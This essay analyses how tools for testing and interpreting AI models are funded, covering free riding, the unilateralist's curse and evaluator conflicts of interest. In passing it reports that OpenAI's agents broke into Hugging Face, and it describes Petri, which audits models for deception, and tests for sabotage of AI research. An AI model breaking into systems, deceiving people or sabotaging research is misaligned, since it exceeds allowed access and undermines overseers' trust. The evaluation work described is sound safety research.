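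Funding is more concentrated than it appears if a well-known foundation has made grants that neither it nor the recipients have announced, and less concentrated if an evaluator also has many small private donors. Better reporting would help. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard checklist for evaluation reports, covering who the auditor is, what access and resources it had, and how it protected the integrity of the process. Filling in such a checklist takes little work compared with running the tests.

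The share of outside work also depends on what a test measures. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting on these topics is sparse and often superficial. The theory of externalities would predict this, because a company has more reason to pay for a test that helps it build or sell a model than for one that measures harm to other people.

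### Inspect

The UK government paid for Inspect from the start. Engineers at what was then the AI Safety Institute built the framework. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) describes it as a joint effort with a second government unit, the Incubator for AI. The article also wrongly calls Inspect the first open-source tool for evaluating AI, since EleutherAI's evaluation harness is several years older. The UK government claimed only that Inspect was the first such platform released by a state-backed body.

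The institute needed Inspect for its own tests but also expected to gain from giving it away. J.J. Allaire, who leads the project, argued that outside contributors would improve the framework quickly and that open code would help sceptical officials trust the results. He added in *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) that the release would let the institute influence the standards other organisations follow. Economists find similar private gains when companies release software.

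The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave a less self-interested reason. He called the release an effort to "contribute back" to open-source AI, and named GPT-NeoX and Pythia among the projects that had inspired the institute. Both are language models from EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers. Unpaid work may therefore have made a government more willing to pay. Seed money also makes later donors more willing to give, but it covers part of the same project's cost, whereas these volunteers had worked on other projects.

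No separate cost for Inspect seems to be public. The institute's budget of £66 million a year is a very loose upper limit, because it also pays more than 100 technical staff to do many other things. If five engineers worked on Inspect at a full cost of £200,000 each, they would account for about 1.5% of the budget. Paying for the whole framework is a much smaller decision for a funder of that size than a $50,000 pledge would be for a small laboratory.

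The UK AI Security Institute already gave away Inspect, and in June 2026 it began to give away other parts of the software behind its evaluations. It now shares the development of Inspect with the non-profit Meridian Labs.

### Petri and other tools from AI companies

Anthropic's Petri automates tests that would otherwise take researchers many hours. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. One AI model, the auditor, plays out the situation with the model under test, and a second model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial with 111 instructions and 14 leading models.

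Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers developed Petri, and the company released it in October 2025. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would have had a reason to build the tool even if nobody else could use it. Outsiders soon benefited too, including the UK institute, which made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

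Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic says this will keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that others see its results as neutral. A rival might hesitate to publish scores from a tool Anthropic controls, and a government might hesitate to rely on them. If so, the transfer makes other organisations willing to pay more for Petri, even without any change to the code.

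The simple models leave this out because they assume that a tool is worth the same to its users whoever owns it. Independence also means the project no longer has an obvious funder, as it did when Anthropic ran it. Somebody has to cover the salaries at Meridian Labs, and it is unclear how far Anthropic, the UK institute and others share that cost.

Anthropic's fellows wrote a circuit-tracing library with the group that runs Neuronpedia. The library traces how features inside a model combine to produce a particular answer. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training them had a high fixed cost, but the finished files are nearly free to copy and need little maintenance.

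### Tools that began outside governments and companies

In October 2024 METR announced funding from the Audacious Project, which pools money from donors to fund ambitious plans. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the donors provided about $38 million for work with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's share pays for researchers and experiments as well as tools. The grant shows that several donors can together fund years of evaluation work when an established organisation coordinates them.

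HELM, a framework from Stanford University, runs many language models through the same tests and publishes the results side by side. EleutherAI's evaluation harness is similar, and volunteers wrote much of it.

TransformerLens, the interpretability library that received emergency money in 2025, started as the work of one researcher, Neel Nanda. At that stage it mainly required his time, and it was useful for his own research. Other programmers took over maintenance as more people came to depend on it.

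| Tool | Who built it | Who paid first | Support since then | Likely case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | UK government | The institute and Meridian Labs, with code from outsiders | Single funder |
| Petri | Anthropic's fellows | Anthropic | Meridian Labs | Single funder |
| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic's fellows and Neuronpedia's developers | Mainly Anthropic | Unclear | Single funder |
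| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Google | Little needed | Single funder |
| METR's tools | METR | Philanthropic donors | Several large donors | Unclear |
| HELM | Stanford researchers | Stanford and outside grants | Unclear | Unclear |
| EleutherAI's harness | Volunteers and staff | Mostly volunteers, with their time | EleutherAI and outside programmers | Unclear |
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | Nanda, mainly with his time | Volunteers and small grants | Single contributor, then pooling |

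Coefficient was not clearly the first funder of any of these tools, although its grants to universities and non-profits may have covered part of the cost of some. It could still matter a great deal to the researchers who use them. But taken alone, its 72% share of philanthropic giving is a misleading guide to where tools come from.

### How the models fare

An organisation that pays the whole cost of a tool presumably values it at least that much. On this reasoning, the first four tools in the table belong to the single-funder case, and they fit Olson's prediction that everyone else gets the good for free. This is a weak test, because one can always infer a high valuation from a purchase. A proper test would require an estimate of how much the UK government valued a tool like Inspect before it decided to build it.

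We learn even less when a tool has several contributors. The three regrantors who kept Inspect Evals going may each have given as much as they were willing to, in which case none would have paid the full $50,000 alone. Or any one of them might have paid it all if the other two had refused. The payments would look the same in both cases. The same problem applies to the volunteers behind EleutherAI's harness, and nobody knows what their time was worth to them.

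Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test, has received large grants from Coefficient, but it also lists $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah in January 2025 and $100,000 from Carl Shulman in March 2023, both for general support. These gifts do not fit the standard model's prediction that small donors stop giving once a much richer donor with similar tastes pays. The donors may have enjoyed the act of giving (a "warm glow"), or they may have believed that Epoch needed more money than Coefficient was willing to provide.

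Other gifts to Epoch fit Chung's model of donors who favour different projects. Sentinel Bio gave $80,000 one year and $85,000 the next, most recently for tracking AI models used in biology. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of a new FrontierMath collection of open problems. Neither could count on a general funder to choose the exact project it wanted, so neither had much chance to free ride.

The evidence for the best-shot model is also mixed. Organisations have maintained Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness at the same time, which they would have had little reason to do if only the best framework counted. The three overlap but are not interchangeable. HELM is strongest as a public comparison of many models, while Inspect suits long tests in which a model uses tools. Petri fits the best-shot model better, because its developers built it into the same collection of software as Inspect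 instead of keeping it separate.

### Tools that nobody built

The table includes only tools that were built, so it may overstate how often a single funder is willing to pay for one. Suppose developers have 100 ideas for tools. A single funder would pay for 20, another 50 are worth building but need pooled money, and the remaining 30 would cost more than they are worth to potential contributors. If 90% of the first group, 10% of the second and none of the third get built, there will be 18 tools with a single funder and 5 with pooled money. Single funders would then have paid for 78% of the finished tools, although they were willing to pay for only 20% of the ideas.

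A list of finished tools can't show how often pooling fails, because it leaves out the 45 pooled projects that nobody built. Developers rarely publish records of such projects.

A new initiative called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, with an average grant of about $30,300. If all 33 came from the endorsed group, 58 endorsed projects received no grant, and funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million more.

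That sum is small compared with Coefficient's budget, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere. The applications covered all kinds of AI safety work, so how many were for tools is unknown.

A good proposal can fail for reasons other than lack of money. In September 2026, the chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds wrote that problems with the process had blocked some applications that evaluators had recommended funding.

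*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no organisation that combined dedicated computing power, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years to test AI systems used in African settings. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

Two organisations, Sunbird and Lelapa, produced high-quality evaluations with project grants. But a model can change after the project ends, and the team that knew how to test it may have moved on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* therefore calls for funding that lasts several years.

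African governments, companies and foreign donors may together value the missing capacity at more than it costs but have no one to organise them, or their combined valuations may be too low. A donor could get some evidence about which is true by offering to pay half the cost for five years if others pay the rest. If they did, the problem was a lack of organisation. If they refused, the reason would be less clear, since each might be waiting for the others to pay.

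## Risks of relying on one large funder, and of having many

A funded tool can still serve its users badly if the funder leaves, overlooks part of the work or has a stake in the results. Having several large funders might avoid these problems, but they could also back harmful projects that a sole funder would have turned down.

### The case for several large funders

Advisers to rich donors have argued for having several large funders. They stand to gain from this, because new foundations need advice and new money might go to funds the advisers run.

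If a developer gets nearly all its money from one foundation, a single programme officer's decision can end the project, and the developer may start planning around what that officer is likely to approve. A funder can also fail suddenly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes non-profits that had counted on grants from the Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, and says some also had to give back money.

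More funders don't always make a tool's funding safer, though. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, so a tool with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. With four equal funders who decide independently, the chance of losing all of them is one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least one is 34%. If the developers can keep going on 70% of their budget, they can survive one withdrawal, and their chance of failure is 5%. If they need 80%, any withdrawal stops the work, and their chance of failure is 34%, compared with 10% for a single funder. A tool needs some reserves, or funders willing to increase their gifts, before it benefits from having several funders.

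A dominant funder also overlooks some good proposals. If it wrongly rejects 30% of them, the developers have no other large funder to apply to. If three foundations each had that error rate and made independent mistakes, all three would reject only 2.7% of good proposals. Small contributors may not fill the gap, since in experiments they tend to follow the richest contributor's preferences. *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (McKey, 2025) summarises the political theorist Rob Reich's view that foundations are unaccountable but can fund a variety of public goods that governments neglect. When one foundation dominates a field, it is just as unaccountable, but the field gets less of that variety.

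A large foundation may also be poorly suited to making small grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If 60 people handled the $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, each would have to give out about $31 million. That would take 17 grants of Coefficient's average size in 2025, or about 750 of Manifund's average size. A grantmaker with that much to give out has little time for a library that needs $40,000.

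### The case for one

The same shortage of grantmakers is also an argument against new foundations, which may simply hire staff away from existing ones. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its work in this area. He also said it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding, a problem that new foundations wouldn't solve unless they helped create projects. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that money from AI fortunes will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it, which would make experienced staff even scarcer.

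Small foundations also cost more to run for each dollar they give. If every foundation needs $1 million a year for lawyers, accountants and office staff, one that gives $100 million spends 1% on top of its grants. Five that give $20 million each spend 5%, and the extra $4 million would pay for two frameworks. With more funders, developers have to write more applications, and more grant officers read the same ones. Two foundations may also each give a tool the full amount it needs without knowing about the other's grant.

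A single grantmaker can serve many donors without these drawbacks. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and Moskovitz. That makes Coefficient's income less dependent on one couple. But the same staff judge the proposals, so a tool they overlook may gain nothing from the additional donors.

Coefficient may become less dominant. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

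### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to having many funders is that any one of them can back a harmful project, even if all the others think it a bad idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no funder is selfish or biased, because each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of a project's value, and the project goes ahead if the most optimistic funder thinks it worthwhile.

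If each of *n* independent funders has a probability *p* of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When *p* is 5%, the probability is 5% with one funder, 14% with three and 40% with ten. The same formula explains why a larger group of users is more likely to include someone willing to pay for a tool. Adding funders makes both good and bad projects more likely to get money.

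How much the curse matters therefore depends on how the harm from bad projects compares with the benefit from good ones. For example, three funders might each back 5% of harmful projects and reject 30% of good ones.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good project gets none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One funder | 5% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 14% | 3% |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 22% |

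Suppose 90 out of 100 proposals are good and 10 are harmful, and the funders have enough money for all of them. If approval from any one of the three funders is enough, about 25 more good projects and one more harmful project get funded than if a single funder decides. That is an improvement unless the damage from a harmful project is more than about 27 times the benefit of a good one. Requiring two of the three to agree funds more good projects and fewer harmful ones than relying on a single funder, but it loses many of the good projects that would be funded if one approval were enough.

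Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote like this as one remedy. They also suggest sharing evidence before deciding, which is fairly easy in a field with so few grantmakers, and deferring to existing laws and institutions.

Funders who can't communicate can still adjust their own standards. Each should ask what a project is probably worth if every other funder has judged it harmful, because its own decision matters only in that case. In an example where true values and estimation errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone funder should back any project with an estimated value above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two funders and to 1 with four. But a refusal isn't always evidence that a project is harmful. If three foundations turned a library down because they had no time to read the application, a fourth learns nothing about the library's quality from their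 refusals.

Letting one member of the group decide also avoids the unilateralist's curse, so the paper gives some support to a single dominant funder. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest member may act. They add that this rule does not protect against the tallest member's own errors, and people raise the same objection to a dominant foundation.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member can block a project, as in a funding pool that needs every contribution. If a good tool needs ten funders and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the tool has about a 40% chance of not being funded.

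### How far the curse applies to tools

Most shared tools can do only limited damage. A poor interpretability library wastes its funder's money and some researchers' time, but users can stop using it. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder for actions that can be undone, although people may not notice the harm at once. For example, a framework with a scoring fault might lead a developer to release an unsafe model before anyone finds the fault.

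The danger is greater when the tool could help someone cause harm. A collection of realistic hacking exercises with worked solutions could be used to train an attacker's model as well as to test a defender's. If one of ten funders pays for the collection and insists on releasing it openly, the other nine can't recall the copies.

Until that point, though, the decision is reversible. Funders could let anyone build such a collection and hold the vote before its release, when they would also know more about what it contains. For an ordinary testing framework or a set of reading-comprehension questions, the delay caused by a vote would probably do more harm than the vote would prevent.

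### When developers pay for tests of their own models

Even if everyone judges a project's value correctly, a funder may prefer a particular result. A company that hires an evaluator to test its model can hire a different evaluator next time.

Suppose an evaluator expects a contract to earn it $200,000 a year in profit for five more years. Reporting a serious fault would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $400,000. If the evaluator leaves the fault out, there is a 10% chance that the omission becomes public and costs it $3 million in other business, an expected loss of $300,000. An evaluator who cared only about money would leave the fault out. Most evaluators presumably care about more than money, but the same pressure could affect smaller choices, such as which tests to run or how to word a doubtful result.

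If all developers pay into a pool that assigns evaluators at random and pays them the same fee whatever they find, a critical report no longer puts the $400,000 at risk. A pool that lets each developer choose its evaluator would change little. Large contributors to a voluntary pool can also threaten to leave, and the developers might all prefer tests that every model passes.

A compulsory levy stops developers from threatening to leave and from free riding. It could also be small. Anthropic's market value in late November was $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. That implies sales of about $37 billion, so a levy of 0.1% of sales would raise about $37 million a year from Anthropic alone, roughly eighty times what a full team for Inspect Evals would have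 cost. Developers would still have reasons to lobby over the rate and who ran the fund.

A government that pays from general taxation doesn't need the developers' money. But it may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and it can cut an evaluator's budget for unrelated reasons, as Arcadia found. None of these arrangements gives evaluators a right to test models before release. If a company can refuse access to an evaluator who was harsh last time, the conflict of interest remains no matter who pays.

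Gifts from a company's staff are harder to classify. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has said that employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers, according to Transformer, which itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Even if no employee asked for a favourable review, an evaluator that got 60% of its budget from people with Anthropic shares would know that a damaging report could make its donors poorer, and perhaps less friendly towards it.

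The form of a gift also affects an evaluator's independence. KSL reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. An evaluator that received shares directly would, until it sold them, own part of the company it was reviewing. A donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, could sell the shares and pay the evaluator in cash, but the evaluator would still depend on the donors.

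Donors from the industry may also favour groups that don't threaten it. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that motive, because funders reject many applications for other reasons.

These conflicts are less severe for shared software than for judgements of particular models, because anyone can read an open framework's code and check whether it favours its sponsor's models. It is harder to see which tests a sponsor chose not to pay for.

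### Funders whose money depends on the same companies

Ten donors are less diverse than they seem if they all hold shares in the same AI company. Stan (September 2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example was Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose founders were early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient also helped Redwood get started, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

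Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has since gone public, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at that price. The pledge's value has changed a great deal since then with the share price (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*).

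| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value of the founders' pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | $155 billion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | $165 billion |

The pledge rose in value by about $65 billion in eight days, roughly 35 times what the thirteen AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. A donor who plans to give a fixed share of their wealth would have to keep revising the amount.

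For *n* donors who give equal amounts on average, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two donors' gifts, the total is as steady as it would be with

n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent donors. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten donors count as 1.8 and a hundred count as 2.0. However many more donors join, the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or two. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI safety funders, but it is probably high among Anthropic's employees. Moskovitz and Tuna have another source of wealth in Facebook, though its parent, Meta, is an AI developer too.

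Grants needn't vary as much as a donor's wealth. A donor with $100 million can lose a third of it and still give $50,000 to a framework. Moskovitz and Tuna have also moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit, so it is no longer part of their personal fortunes, though it would still lose value if the shares fell.

If AI companies prosper because their models are becoming more capable, donors who hold shares in them have more money to give for evaluation as the need for it grows. The worst case is a serious accident that destroys the companies' value and makes better testing urgent at the same time. Donors could protect tools against that by selling some shares early and setting the cash aside for several years of grants.

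Little of the new money could have reached tools by early December. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Shortly before the listing, Mint's *New AI millionaires want wealth advisers* reported that only a handful of major gifts had come from AI founders. Advisers often recommend donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose recipients later, so even a large gift may not pay an engineer for some time.

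Anthropic's plan would tie giving to its value even more closely. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of Anthropic's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. If it were $1.5 trillion, the first 50% rise and the extra 2% would more than double the fund's holding, from $75 billion to about $158 billion. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so an evaluator that took the fund's money would face the same conflict as one that the company paid directly. The fund may also do little for shared tools, because Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company.

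### What an open licence protects

An open licence prevents a dominant funder from taking a tool away. If the funder leaves or pushes the tool in an unwelcome direction, users can start a fork, a separate version of the code, without the funder's permission, though they need money to maintain it themselves.

Suppose an evaluation framework costs $500,000 a year to maintain, and its funder tells the developers to drop features that forty groups use. If each group loses $20,000 a year, together they lose $800,000, so a fork that restored the features would be worth its cost, but the groups would have to pool their money to pay for it. If the same decision cost one institute $600,000 a year, it would pay for the fork itself. A funder who knew this might never drop the features. A licence that allows forks therefore protects small users best when a large user has similar needs.

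Users could also keep using the last good version without maintaining it. That works for a while, but if a fifth of the working tests stop running each year because other software changes, only about half still work after three years.

Forks create a further problem for tools that people use to compare results. If half the users move to a fork that scores answers differently, readers can no longer compare scores across the two versions. Users may accept some decisions they dislike to avoid this, which leaves the funder with more power than users would expect from the licence. Moving the original project to a new maintainer avoids the split, but usually requires the old maintainer's cooperation.

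A licence for the code helps even less when a tool depends on more than its code. It doesn't supply GPUs for a hosted service or give users a test's secret questions. For a hosted service, a funder's written promise to give a year's notice before ending its support would be more useful, because the machines could keep running while the operator looked for another funder.
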